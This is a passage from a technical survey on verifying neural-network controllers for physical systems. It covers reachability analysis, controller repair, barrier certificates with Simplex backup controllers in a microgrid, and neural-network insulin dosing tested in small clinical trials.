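Two of the other three tools don't support most of these problems. The third, CROWN-Reach, proved only the attitude requirement. However, Akinwande and colleagues had to modify it to run in discrete time, so it may do better on the original problems.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes and is faster on the three problems in which a vehicle turns. CLIPPER encloses the states in axis-aligned boxes, which grow when the set rotates, so it needs more splits to compensate.

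The tools can therefore verify systems with up to six variables, 50 steps and 500 neurons, usually in seconds or minutes. No tool could verify the quadrotor, a drone with 12 variables. The likely reasons are its larger number of variables and its wide set of starting states. The size of its network isn't the obstacle, because CLIPPER verified the attitude controller, whose network has the same number of neurons, in 3.5 seconds. CLIPPER also calculated the reachable sets of a 12-variable aeroplane for 20 steps in under 15 seconds, but that aeroplane violates its requirement.

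On all 12 problems, CLIPPER split only state variables, not neurons. In the first pass on the Unicycle car, all but seven of the network's 500 neurons were known to be either always active or always inactive. Most of the looseness in the bounds came from the model of the car. With networks this small, better bounds on the dynamics would probably help more than a better network verifier.

These proofs apply to a discrete-time model, so they don't cover what a real machine does between steps or account for the model's error. The TORA result is also hard to interpret, because the time step of 1 given in the paper would take the cart's position from about 0.65 to about −2.6 in three steps, outside the required range of −2 to 2. The experiment probably used a shorter step, in which case the proof covers less time than the paper implies.

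Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on a car that brakes for a stopped obstacle, using a network that works from generated camera images. An earlier study had divided the distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of those safe, leaving 2,752 undecided. But 1,105 of the new proofs follow from a simple calculation that ignores the network and shows that drag alone would stop the car before the obstacle, even if it never braked. Analyzing the network took much more computation and added only 11 cells.

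### Training networks that are easier to verify

The two navigation networks are the same size, but one was trained to withstand small changes in its input. CORA verified that network 36 times as fast as the other, and CLIPPER verified it eight times as fast. As with the ACAS Xu safety nets, verification time depended heavily on how the network was trained.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, use this by calculating reachable sets during training. In outline, they minimise

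loss = ordinary training error + penalty for large reachable sets

Every operation in the tool DiffReach is differentiable, so the training algorithm can compute how a small change to each weight would change the size of the reachable sets. Training starts with short runs and little uncertainty, and both increase gradually. Without a penalty on the size of the reachable sets, engineers may have to train a network, fail to verify it, and start again.

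DiffReach represents the states by Taylor models and bounds the network with the same kind of lines as alpha-beta-CROWN. Ordinary Taylor models keep changing in size, which makes them poorly suited to graphics chips, so Shen and Chou allow only linear terms and a few quadratic ones. The number of coefficients then grows with the square of the number of variables, rather than with the cube as it would if all quadratic terms were included. They tested the tool on systems with up to 72 variables and used it to plan movements for a simulated quadrotor and a real robot that pushes a T-shaped object.

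The penalty makes the sets small but doesn't guarantee that they avoid unsafe states, so each network still needs a separate check. For tasks such as pushing, the model is itself a trained network, so the real object may leave the calculated sets.

Li and colleagues report a similar benefit for controllers trained together with a mathematical certificate of their behaviour. For a simplified quadrotor, including the verifier's bounds in training made verification five times as fast.

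### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

When a proof fails because of a real fault, the sets show where the system becomes unsafe, but the mistake may have happened much earlier. In the coarse car model used earlier to compute a safe region, the car can lower its speed by one per step and then moves forward by its new speed. If the car is at distance 9 from the obstacle with speed 4, and the controller keeps that speed for one step before braking, the distance falls to 5, then 2, then 0, and on the fourth step the car hits the obstacle. No action at distance 5 or closer could have prevented the collision. If the car had braked at distance 9, it would have stopped at distance 3.

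*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, November 2026) describes ReachECO, which automates this search. It runs the forward calculation until a set of states fails, then looks for another action from those states that would keep the system safe. If there is none, it goes back one step and looks for actions that keep the system safe for two steps, then three, and so on. Each successful search produces a constraint, such as "brake in these states, and then brake or coast in the next ones". A solver selects actions that satisfy all the constraints so far while staying close to the original controller. The forward calculation then resumes from the earliest step affected by the change.

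This works because the controllers divide the states into a finite number of box-shaped cells and output one fixed action in each. The action within a cell is known exactly, so the analysis does not have to bound a network's output and does not lose the connection between state and action. A repair can also change the action in one cell without affecting the others. In an ordinary network, changing a weight usually alters the output in many states, so fixing one fault can create another. The search is certain to end because there are finitely many cells and actions.

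The constraints can still conflict, because two failures may require different actions in the same cell. When this happens, ReachECO goes further back in time for at least one of the failures. If it reaches the starting states without finding a solution, the verdict is "unknown".

Kresse and colleagues use controllers that are trained like neural networks but run as digital circuits made of small lookup tables. They store the repairs in an additional circuit that recognises the repaired cells and corrects the output there. On adaptive cruise control, ReachECO repaired all five controllers. It also proved them safe for unlimited time, because the reachable set stopped growing, as in the proof for Horizontal CAS.

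The time depended on how much ReachECO knew about states from which a crash is unavoidable. For starting gaps of up to 30:

| What ReachECO knows about these states | Average time |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and it doesn't record any | 163 s |
| Nothing at first, but it records those it finds | 29 s |
| Some of them, calculated in advance | 11 s |
| All of them | 3 s |

For gaps of up to 100, ReachECO took 2 seconds when given all of these states, and changed the controller's action in about 8% of cases. Retraining the same controllers on the failures took 25 seconds and changed the action in 97% of cases. Given only the condition that the cars must not touch, ReachECO took 19 seconds, but it also needed full braking specified as the action to try, because a search over all 11 possible actions would have been too large. Another retraining method, also given only the collision condition, produced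 no controller that was safe in every test.

Some repairs may be unnecessary. A controller for a small vehicle had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the forward calculation found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those cells contained a rare fault or the enclosures were too loose. The difference hardly matters for safety if the repaired controller still does its job.

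ReachECO also produced provably safe controllers for the spacecraft docking task, on which every tool in the CLIPPER comparison failed or wasn't supported. Kresse and colleagues trained their own controllers rather than verifying the network from that comparison. An engineer who is free to choose the type of controller may therefore get a proof that isn't available for an ordinary network. So far, this has worked only for systems with few variables. The search requires a lot of computation when the mistake lies many steps before the failure, and engineers still have to work out the bounds on each system's motion separately.

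## A microgrid: certificates and a backup controller

Reachability analysis usually covers a fixed number of steps, but a power grid has to run indefinitely. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that can prove safety for unlimited time without reachable sets. Finding one is much easier for a simple controller than for a large neural network. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses both kinds of controller in a simulated microgrid, a small power system with its own generators. The network regulates the voltage. If its next command could be unsafe, a monitor switches control to the simple backup controller, which has a certificate.

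### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function h of the state that meets three conditions:

1. h is zero or positive in every starting state.
2. h is negative in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever h is zero, it is rising.

To become unsafe, the system would have to take h from positive to negative, and so through zero. It can't, because h rises there. (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use the same conditions with the signs reversed.)

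For a car that approaches an obstacle and always brakes at 5 m/s², one certificate is

h = d − v²/8

A collision makes d negative, which makes h negative too. If the car brakes with deceleration a, h changes at a rate of −v + va/4. With full braking this is v/4, so h rises until the car stops. The certificate therefore proves that the car is safe if it starts with v² ≤ 8d. The largest safe region also includes states with v² up to 10d, but a certificate doesn't have to cover all of it. The certificate depends on the controller. If the car coasts, h falls, so the same function doesn't prove that the car is safe.

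A Lyapunov function is a related tool for proving that a system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For the robot that halves its distance x to the wall at every step, V = x is a Lyapunov function. If V falls throughout the region where V is below some limit ρ, the system can't leave that region, so ρ − V can serve as a barrier certificate.

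### Switching to a backup controller

The arrangement of network, monitor and backup controller is called Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally developed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems.

Before each of the network's commands takes effect, the monitor predicts the state it would lead to. It then checks whether that state is recoverable, meaning that the backup controller could keep the system safe from there. If so, the network stays in control. Otherwise the backup controller takes over immediately. It can still keep the system safe because the monitor checked one step earlier that the current state would be recoverable.

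Suppose the car is 50 m from the obstacle at 19.9 m/s, so h is 0.5 m. If the network commands the car to coast for a tenth of a second, h would fall to −1.5 m, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup controller brakes fully. If the network commands braking at 4.5 m/s², h would rise, so the monitor allows it. Rejecting the coasting command is stricter than necessary, because the car would still be 48 m away and need only 39.6 m to stop, but the certificate doesn't cover that state.

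The backup controller doesn't have to do the network's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this asymmetry between the two controllers as fundamental to Simplex. For example, a car's backup controller only has to stop the car, not drive it to its destination.

### Voltage control in the microgrid

The microgrid has solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The network controls the inverter, which converts the solar panels' direct current into alternating current. The inverter's voltage must stay within 3% of 480 V (465.6 to 494.4 V). The controller sends a new command every 3.2 milliseconds.

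The network has four hidden layers of 128 neurons. Damare and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, not imitation, with a large penalty for commands that the monitor would reject. The same safety argument would apply to a network trained by imitation, because the monitor uses only the current state and the proposed command. The backup is a standard droop controller, which adjusts the voltage in proportion to the difference between the desired and actual power.

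To find a certificate for the droop controller, Damare and colleagues start from a Lyapunov function and take the largest region within the voltage limits where the function stays below a fixed value. They then enlarge this region step by step with sum-of-squares optimisation, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares. The resulting certificates are polynomials with 41 to 92 terms.

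Engineers normally have to design the switching rule separately for each system. Damare and colleagues derive it from the certificate. They predict the value of h at the end of the next control period, η, with a Taylor expansion:

predicted h = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

The derivatives describe how h changes under the network's proposed command. The formula leaves out all terms after the nth, so they also calculate λ, an upper limit on the resulting error anywhere in the normal operating range. The backup controller takes over if

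predicted h − λ ≤ 0

The backup controller also takes over if the system is close enough to the edge of the operating range that it could leave within one period, because λ would not be valid outside that range. The monitor only has to evaluate a polynomial, whereas an earlier version of this method computed a reachable set at every step.

The published proof has a small gap. It uses the predicted value of h at the end of the period as a lower bound for the whole period, but h could dip below zero and recover before the period ends. That is unlikely within 3.2 milliseconds, and using the polynomial's lowest value over the period would rule it out.

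### How often the monitor switched

Damare and colleagues compared the two controllers in 100 simulated runs for each of three versions of the microgrid. The table shows how long the voltage took to come within 1 V of its target and how far it was from the target on average after that.

| Microgrid | Network | Droop controller |
|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the main grid | 67.5 ms, then 0.11 V | 102.3 ms, then 0.42 V |
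| Solar and diesel, on its own | 76.8 ms, then 0.13 V | 108.8 ms, then 0.51 V |
| Solar, diesel and battery, on its own | 81.1 ms, then 0.15 V | 115.7 ms, then 0.58 V |

The monitor never switched to the backup controller in the network's runs, so it did not reduce performance. Each run lasted ten seconds, and together the runs included about 940,000 commands.

A monitor that never switches might be too lenient, so they also tried a dummy controller that keeps raising the voltage. On average, the monitor switched after 127.4 steps and the voltage would have passed its limit after 130.2, so the monitor intervened about three steps, or a hundredth of a second, before a violation. They also searched for states that would mislead the network. Starting from 100,000 states for each of the three versions, they found 8, 6 and 5 states from which the network alone would break the voltage limits. With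 the monitor, the voltage stayed within its limits in all 19 cases.

The certificate applies to a simplified set of equations, while the tests ran on a detailed power simulator. With only the solar panels connected, the voltages in the two models differed by at most 0.4 V under the droop controller. In the dummy test, which used the same solar-only version, the monitor switched at 492.1 V on average, 2.3 V below the limit. This margin is larger than the observed difference, but the proof doesn't account for model error. It also assumes that the battery doesn't switch between charging and discharging during a run.

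### Returning control and retraining the network

In the original Simplex arrangement, the backup controller stays in control until someone re-enables the other one. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, return control automatically and retrain the network in the meantime. The microgrid uses this method too. Its monitor returns control once

h ≥ m × η × |h′|

and the system is also far enough from the edge of its operating range. At its current rate of change, h would then need at least m control periods to reach zero. This rule doesn't affect safety, because the monitor still tests every later command. It only prevents rapid switching back and forth. With m between 2 and 4, the droop controller kept control for an average of 7 to 19 periods, or up to 0.06 seconds.

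While the backup controller is active, the network still outputs commands, but they are not carried out. The software simulates each one's effect for one step and penalises the commands the monitor would have rejected.

Phan and colleagues tried replacing the bad commands in the training data with the backup controller's good ones, using a pendulum that the controller has to balance upright. Networks trained this way proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks trained with penalties never did. The likely reason is that a network can't learn to avoid commands that never appear in its training data.

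They also tested retraining on a simulated rover that drives to a target between obstacles. The monitor switched to the backup controller in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 training updates. In a separate test of 1,000 runs without the backup controller, retraining reduced the number of runs with an unrecoverable command from 100 to 8 and raised the number that reached the target from 865 to 970. Another three million samples of ordinary training helped less, probably because retraining concentrates on the situations in which the network fails.

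The remaining 8 runs show why the monitor has to stay in place. In the microgrid, retraining corrected all the known failures when m was 3 or 4, but not when m was 2, which left the network less time to retrain.

### Testing a whole plan before using it

A network that imitates MPC can do without a separate backup controller if it outputs the whole plan instead of just the first action. Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks*, repeat these steps each time the controller needs a new action:

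1. The network outputs a plan of ten actions for the current state.
2. The software simulates the plan. The plan is valid if it satisfies every constraint and ends in a known safe region around the target.
3. If the plan is valid, the software compares its cost with that of the previous plan, shifted by one step, and keeps the cheaper of the two. If the new plan isn't valid, it keeps the shifted plan.
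4. The system carries out the first action of the plan it has kept.

As in robust MPC, a simple controller supplies the missing last action of the shifted plan, so each valid plan leads to another. The system is therefore safe with any network, however inaccurate, if it starts with a valid plan and the model is exact. Comparing the costs also ensures that the system eventually settles at its target.

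Hose and colleagues tested the method on a stirred tank reactor and a quadcopter flying near a wall.

| | Reactor | Quadcopter |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 10 |
| Safe runs with the network alone | 99.9% | 84.8% |
| Safe runs with the check | 100% | 100% |
| Steps that used the shifted plan | 48.8% | 8.2% |
| Time for network and check | 0.083 ms | 0.211 ms |
| Time for the MPC solver (the lower of two reported figures) | 430 ms | 1,592 ms |

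The network and the check together were about 5,000 times as fast as the solver for the reactor and 7,500 times as fast for the quadcopter. The solver started every problem from scratch, so a better setup would reduce this advantage. But even a single solver iteration took about ten times as long as the network and the check together. For the reactor, simulating the plan took almost all of the 0.083 milliseconds, and the network itself took only 0.001 milliseconds.

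The reactor used the shifted plan in almost half of all steps, but rarely for safety reasons. In 99.9% of these cases the network's plan scored worse on the control objective than the old one, and in 0.2% it violated a constraint (a plan could do both). For the quadcopter, 72.5% of the rejected plans violated a constraint, and these violations occurred in about 6% of all steps. In one run, the quadcopter hit the wall when the network controlled it alone. With the check, it used the shifted plan for three steps and avoided the wall.

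The quadcopter also shows how much this method reduces the need for training data. Hose and colleagues used 9.6 million training points, about as many as a grid with five values per variable. That is far too few to bound the network's error everywhere, but with this method the error only affects how often the network's plan is usable. They trained the network on a robust MPC because its margins make small errors less likely to invalidate a plan.

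If the model is wrong, however, the quadcopter may deviate from the old plan, and the shifted plan may no longer be valid. Hose and colleagues leave this problem to future work. For bounded model errors, the margins of robust MPC could again help.

### Certificates that are themselves networks

Sum-of-squares optimisation works only for polynomial models, so many researchers train a neural network as the certificate. They usually proceed as follows:

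1. Train the network to satisfy the certificate's conditions on a sample of states.
2. Search for states in which it violates them.
3. Add these states to the training data and retrain.
4. When the search finds no more violations, use a solver to prove the conditions for all states.

The last step is essential, because a learned certificate has the same verification gap as a learned controller. If h decreases on even a small patch of the boundary, the system may escape there. The solver can also be wrong. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, found that an earlier paper's verification code had skipped parts of the state space of a six-variable aircraft model. The corrected code could not verify that system.

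**Checking only the boundary.** *SEEV*, by Zhang, Qin and colleagues, uses the fact that a ReLU network is made of flat pieces. The third condition matters only where h is zero, so *SEEV* checks only the pieces that the boundary crosses. It finds the first by following a line from a safe state to an unsafe one until h changes sign. It then switches one neuron at a time between active and inactive to find the neighbouring pieces, and repeats this until it has found the whole boundary. The slope of h is constant on each piece, which makes the condition much easier to check. The edges where pieces meet need a separate check.

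Training also includes a penalty that reduces the number of pieces along the boundary. For a six-variable spacecraft, it cut this number from 6,371 to 627, and the certificate still covered as much of the safe region. For an eight-variable system, verification took 22 seconds, while the previous exact method had not finished after three hours. Still, these networks are small. When a spacecraft network with two layers of 16 neurons was trained without the penalty, the boundary had so many pieces that verification timed out.

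The functions in *SEEV* are control barrier functions, which prove that a safe action exists rather than that a particular controller is safe. A filter can then change the network's action just enough to make it safe, instead of switching to a backup controller. For the car, it could require

−v + va/4 ≥ −h

At 50 m and 19.9 m/s, this means braking at 3.9 m/s² or more. If the network commands braking at 3 m/s², the filter raises this to 3.9 rather than 5. The filter allows softer braking further from the boundary, where h is larger.

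**Training the controller and the certificate together.** Yang and colleagues train a controller and a Lyapunov function at the same time. They use a fast search for violations during training and run the solver alpha-beta-CROWN only afterwards. The solver checks a box of states around the target. For every state in the box, it must prove that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and the next state is still in the box

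where κ is a small positive number. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, including in states from which the system may never reach the target. For a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, Yang and colleagues always found violations when they used that stricter condition. With the new one, the proof succeeded in 1.1 hours. When the quadrotor had to estimate its state from distance measurements, the proof took 8.9 hours.

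Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, reduced these times to 49 seconds and 0.8 hours. They include the solver's bounds in the training loss and split the box into smaller parts wherever the bounds are too loose, and the solver can later start from these parts. Their proved regions were also 16 and 164 times as large as those of Yang and colleagues.

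Kranzlmüller and colleagues make the proof part of the training. Their loss uses bounds that hold for whole sets of states, so once it reaches zero, the certificate is proved and no separate solver is needed. They succeeded in all ten attempts on each of 13 test systems with up to nine variables. On one with eight variables, their method took 1 second on average, compared with 48 for the established tool FOSSIL, which failed in two of ten attempts. FOSSIL was faster on another system, taking 0.1 seconds compared with 19 for their method. None of these systems has a separate neural controller, and the certificates in their comparison of network designs have only eight to ten hidden neurons.

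**Checking the certificate during operation.** *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) points out that most methods for learning certificates and controllers assume a fully known system and rely on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) avoids some of that work by using a monitor that checks the certificate only in states the system might reach soon. On a six-variable grid of a trillion points, a single path covers only about 100. Because the exact path isn't known in advance, the monitor has to check a somewhat larger region around it.

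If the check fails, the system switches to a backup controller before it reaches the doubtful region. This works only if each check finishes before the next measurement arrives and the warning leaves the backup controller enough time to act. The designer also learns about a faulty certificate only once the system is running, although trying to prove the certificate in advance could have revealed the fault.

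### Does a monitor make it unnecessary to verify the network?

In the microgrid and in the method of Hose and colleagues, the safety proof holds for any network, so the network does not need to be verified. This is a major advantage for networks that are too large for today's solvers. But safety then depends on the backup controller, the model and the timing of the switch.

The backup controller also limits what the network can do. If the car's backup controller brakes at only 3 m/s², the monitor can't allow more than 17.3 m/s at a distance of 50 m, even if the network could brake hard enough to be safe at 22.4 m/s. For some systems, even a modest backup controller is hard to build. An aircraft can't stop in flight the way a car can stop on the road, so its backup controller must also be able to avoid other aircraft. In the hybrid ACAS Xu designs, the stored part of the table serves as the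 backup controller.

An error in the model can affect both the monitor and the backup controller. On a wet road, the monitor may switch too late because the model overestimates the braking force, and the backup controller then can't stop the car. Faulty sensors cause a similar problem, since the monitor tests each command against the measured state. Delays are easier to handle if the designer knows about them. In the microgrid study, the network ran on a computer outside the campus, and its commands arrived one control period late. This need not endanger the grid if the monitor tests each late command against the latest state. A delay in the monitor itself would be more serious, because it had only about three control periods to spare in the dummy test.

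Verifying the network can still be worthwhile, because each switch to the backup controller gives up some of the network's benefit. If the monitor in the microgrid rejected most commands, the voltage would settle about as slowly as with the droop controller alone. A solver can find in advance the states where the network's commands would leave the backup controller unable to recover, even states too rare to appear in test runs. The designer can then retrain the network for those states, or find a backup controller that works in more of them.

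## Insulin delivery: an imitated controller tested on patients

People with type 1 diabetes produce almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, does much of this work for them. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it. Researchers at the University of Virginia (UVA) trained neural networks to imitate their own algorithm, a form of MPC, and used the networks to dose insulin in people. According to Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, no neural network had done this before.

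### A dose can't be taken back

The usual target is a glucose level between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Levels above that range do most of their damage over years. Too much insulin is the immediate danger because it can lower glucose enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness.

A pump can't remove insulin that it has already delivered under the skin. Rapid-acting insulin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026). The sensor's readings also lag behind blood glucose, because it measures glucose in the fluid between cells. The UVA controller sets a new dose every five minutes, so it gives another 12 to 24 doses before the first one has its strongest effect.

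A reading of 120 mg/dL can therefore be harmless or dangerous, depending on how much insulin is still active. If there is too much, stopping the pump at once will not keep glucose from falling below 70 mg/dL, and only eating sugar will. Such a state is outside the pump's safe region, like that of a car 50 m from an obstacle and moving too fast to stop in time.

The UVA controller predicts glucose with a model of five variables: glucose, and insulin at four stages on its way from the skin to where it acts. Its plans must keep the flow of insulin between 0 and 1,000 milliunits per minute and change it by at most 50 from one step to the next. The lower limit on glucose is soft, so a plan may take glucose below 70 but incurs a penalty. The upper limit on insulin is hard but offers little protection, because it allows five units in five minutes, a dangerous dose for many people if they don't eat.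 The controller avoids low glucose mainly through its predictions and its objective, so, like the ACAS Xu table, it isn't a safe control law in the strict sense.

### Why a pump favours a network

One reason to replace the optimiser is that a pump has a small battery and little memory, which the controller shares with the rest of the device. Another is that the number of rounds an optimiser needs varies from one dose to the next, which makes battery life hard to predict. Speed isn't a reason, since five minutes is plenty of time for an optimiser.

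Castillo and colleagues' network takes up 41 kB and needs about 1 kB of working memory. A common type of optimiser would need at least 110 kB of working memory and would have to solve a system of 168 equations several times per dose. They measured the MPC's computing time at 180 times the network's.

### Learning from 12,000 simulated years

The training data came from UVA's diabetes simulator, which contains 100 virtual patients. Castillo and colleagues simulated 4.5 million days with random meals, exercise and changes in insulin sensitivity. At 288 doses a day, the simulations produced about 1.3 billion examples, each pairing a state with the MPC's dose.

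Most of these pairs describe ordinary situations. Since training minimises the average error, a network trained on all of them would fit common states well and rare ones badly. Castillo and colleagues therefore filtered the data. They went through the pairs one by one and kept a pair only if its distance J to the nearest pair already kept was above a threshold. In simplified form,

J = (difference between the states)² + S × (difference between the doses)²

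With S = 0, the filter removes states based only on how close together they are. With a larger S, it keeps two nearly identical states if the MPC gives them different doses. The data is then denser where the dose changes quickly from state to state, whereas the coverage rule for the chemical reactor required the same density everywhere.

To test the filter, they used the stored pairs as a lookup table. For every simulated state, they compared the MPC's dose with the dose stored for the nearest pair:

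| Filter | Pairs kept | Mean difference in dose | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, S = 0 | 11.7 million | 7.36 | 303.25 |
| Fine, S = 0 | 114.4 million | 1.78 | 298.76 |
| Coarse, S = 0.01 | 21.8 million | 0.68 | 6.45 |

Using ten times as much evenly spread data cut the mean difference by three quarters but left the largest difference almost unchanged. If these figures are in milliunits per minute, the unit used for the MPC, a difference of 303 would be 1.5 units of insulin over five minutes. Taking the dose into account reduced this difference to about 0.03 units.

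These errors are for a lookup table, not the network. Castillo and colleagues plot the network's errors but don't state a maximum. They report that filtering the data made the network four times as accurate.

They also conclude that the 1.3 billion pairs contain almost everything the network needs, because towards the end the filter rejected most new states. It rejected 98% with the coarsest threshold but only 76% with the finest, where about a quarter of new states were still unlike any it had kept. The data can also contain only situations that the simulator produces.

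### Fifteen adults in a hotel

Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at UVA published the first trial in 2024. It tested a system they call the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas. Fifteen adults each spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, with the same meals and activities both times. The network controlled the pump in one session and the original MPC did in the other, in random order. This crossover design suits an imitated controller well because it compares the copy with the original in the same person.

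| | Network | Original MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86% | 87% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Variation in glucose, relative to its mean | 29.3% | 29.1% |

No serious adverse events occurred with either controller. Given identical inputs, their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour. The network needed a sixth of the computation, so the team considers it better suited to pumps, according to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). This saving is much smaller than the factor of 180, perhaps because the two figures cover different parts of the software.

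The results are good evidence that the network behaves like the MPC on an ordinary day. They also reflect real sensor errors and real patients' bodies, which a proof about a model leaves out. But the registry entry reproduced in MedPath's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* describes the trial as too small for a formal test of whether the network is no worse than the MPC. The trial is even less adequate for assessing rare harm, since fifteen sessions without a serious event rule out only risks above 18% per session, at 95% confidence.

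The average difference in dose also does not limit the largest difference. Over the network's 300 hours of use, 0.031 units per hour adds up to 9.3 units. The same average could come from tiny differences in every dose, or from two or three large overdoses with perfect agreement the rest of the time. The trial showed no sign of such overdoses, but its 15 sessions may not have included the rare states in which they would occur.

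### A network of 11 kilobytes

In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*, Pryor and colleagues (2025) tested a smaller network in six adults. The network is part of AIDANET, a system that can work as a fully closed loop, meaning that users don't have to announce their meals. Each person used AIDANET for a week at home and their usual treatment for another week, in random order.

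Average glucose was 161 mg/dL with AIDANET and 168 mg/dL with usual treatment. Time in range was 66.4% compared with 63.3%, and time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% compared with 0.9%. There were no serious adverse events. The trial had six people, so these differences could easily be due to chance, and Pryor and colleagues call for larger trials.

This trial also didn't test the imitation itself, because it used the participants' own treatment as the comparison, not the algorithm that the network copies. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2024), AIDANET has a separate component that detects meals and quickly delivers a first dose. A good or bad result could come from that component as much as from the network.

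The evidence on how closely the network imitates the original algorithm comes from a later comparison of their individual commands, which Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*. In 99% of cases, the network's small automatic doses (microboluses) were within 31.7 milliunits of the original algorithm's, and they never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. The network takes up 11 kB, while the previous version took about 3,500 kB.

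For a person whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit of insulin, an extra 31.7 milliunits lowers it by less than 2 mg/dL. Twelve such extra doses in a row would add 0.38 units in an hour and lower glucose by about 19 mg/dL, although the controller would correct part of this as new readings arrived. The remaining 1% is about three commands a day, and the 99% figure does not limit the size of their errors.

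The perfect agreement below 70 is limited evidence of safety, because both controllers probably deliver little or no insulin there and can easily agree. The insulin that causes low glucose usually enters the body an hour or two earlier, while glucose is still normal or high. Comparing the controllers when glucose is normal but a lot of insulin is still active would be a more important test.

### What a formal check would require

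The size of these networks is not a major obstacle to a formal check. The 41 kB network has 384 ReLU neurons and roughly 10,000 weights, about the size of one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. It has 24 layers instead of six, so the bounds would probably be looser. A solver could still try to prove a property of a single decision, such as that the network delivers no insulin if glucose is below 100 mg/dL and falling and at least two units of insulin are still active. Castillo and colleagues don't report any such check.

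Bounding the difference between the network and the MPC in every state would be harder because the network has eight inputs: the model's five variables, an estimate of outside influences such as meals, the rate at which glucose is changing, and the amount of active insulin. Sampling eight inputs at the density used for the reactor would require about 400 trillion training points.

The MPC enforces its dose limits exactly, but the network is only trained on doses that obey them and could exceed them slightly. A few lines of code after the network could cap every dose, which would give some protection without a proof. Castillo and colleagues place the limits inside the MPC and don't describe a separate limiter for the network.

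The cap itself is difficult to choose. For vancomycin, Sirman and colleagues could limit the concentration of the drug directly. With insulin the dangerous quantity is glucose, which also depends on food, exercise and the person. A comparable rule, ignoring meals, would be

present glucose − s × (active insulin + next dose) ≥ 70

where s is how far one unit lowers that person's glucose. Suppose glucose is 150 mg/dL, one unit is still active, and s is 50. The next dose may then be up to 0.6 units. If exercise has raised s to 70, the same dose takes glucose down to 38, and the largest safe dose is only 0.14 units. If s could be as high as 100, the rule forbids any insulin, and the unit already in the body is too much without food. A cap based on the highest possible s would prevent lows but would leave most people with high glucose most of the time.

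The MPC's model has the same difficulty, and Al-Dhaleai and colleagues point out that MPC can perform worse when its model doesn't fit the person. In the full form of the UVA model, insulin's effect is proportional to the glucose level, but the MPC uses a linear version, accurate near 120 mg/dL, to keep the optimisation manageable. At 240 mg/dL, a given amount of active insulin lowers glucose twice as fast in the full model as in the linear one. New measurements every five minutes correct much of this error, but a proof based on the linear model wouldn't apply to the full model, let alone to a person.

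A closed-loop proof would therefore need to assume limits on how much insulin sensitivity can change, how large meals can be and how long someone can exercise. Without such limits no controller is safe, because a person who exercises long enough without eating can have low glucose even after the pump has stopped. The proof could instead assume that the user eats sugar when an alarm sounds, but then it would depend on the user being awake and having sugar at hand.

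### What the FDA allowed

Castillo and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) granted two of the UVA networks an Investigational Device Exemption, which allows researchers to test an unapproved device on people but not to sell it. To get an exemption, researchers normally have to submit results from earlier tests and a plan for limiting risks to participants. Castillo and colleagues don't say what evidence about the networks themselves the FDA asked for.

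According to the University of Virginia's *New UVA clinical trial explores AI powered insulin delivery* (2025), the FDA accepts UVA's simulator for testing insulin controllers, and simulations helped win approval for a trial of a later AIDANET feature. Simulation results are weaker evidence for an imitating network than for other controllers if the network's training data came from the same simulator, because a situation missing from the simulator would be missing from both the training and the test.

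Castillo and colleagues argue that regulators trust MPC solvers because mathematicians have proved how far a solver's answer can be from the ideal one, and that networks need similar proofs. They suggest that their filtered data could provide a formal certificate of training data quality. That would be useful, but a guarantee equivalent to the solver's would have to bound the network's own error.

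In the trials, people provided much of the protection. Pryor and colleagues' participants first used the system in a hotel for three days. At home, each needed a companion who knew the emergency procedures and lived with them or within about 30 minutes, and staff monitored them remotely. The companions and staff backed up the controller, since they could give sugar or call for help, which the pump can't. Both trials also excluded anyone who had had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the previous year, so they provide little evidence about the people at greatest risk.

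### Larger trials

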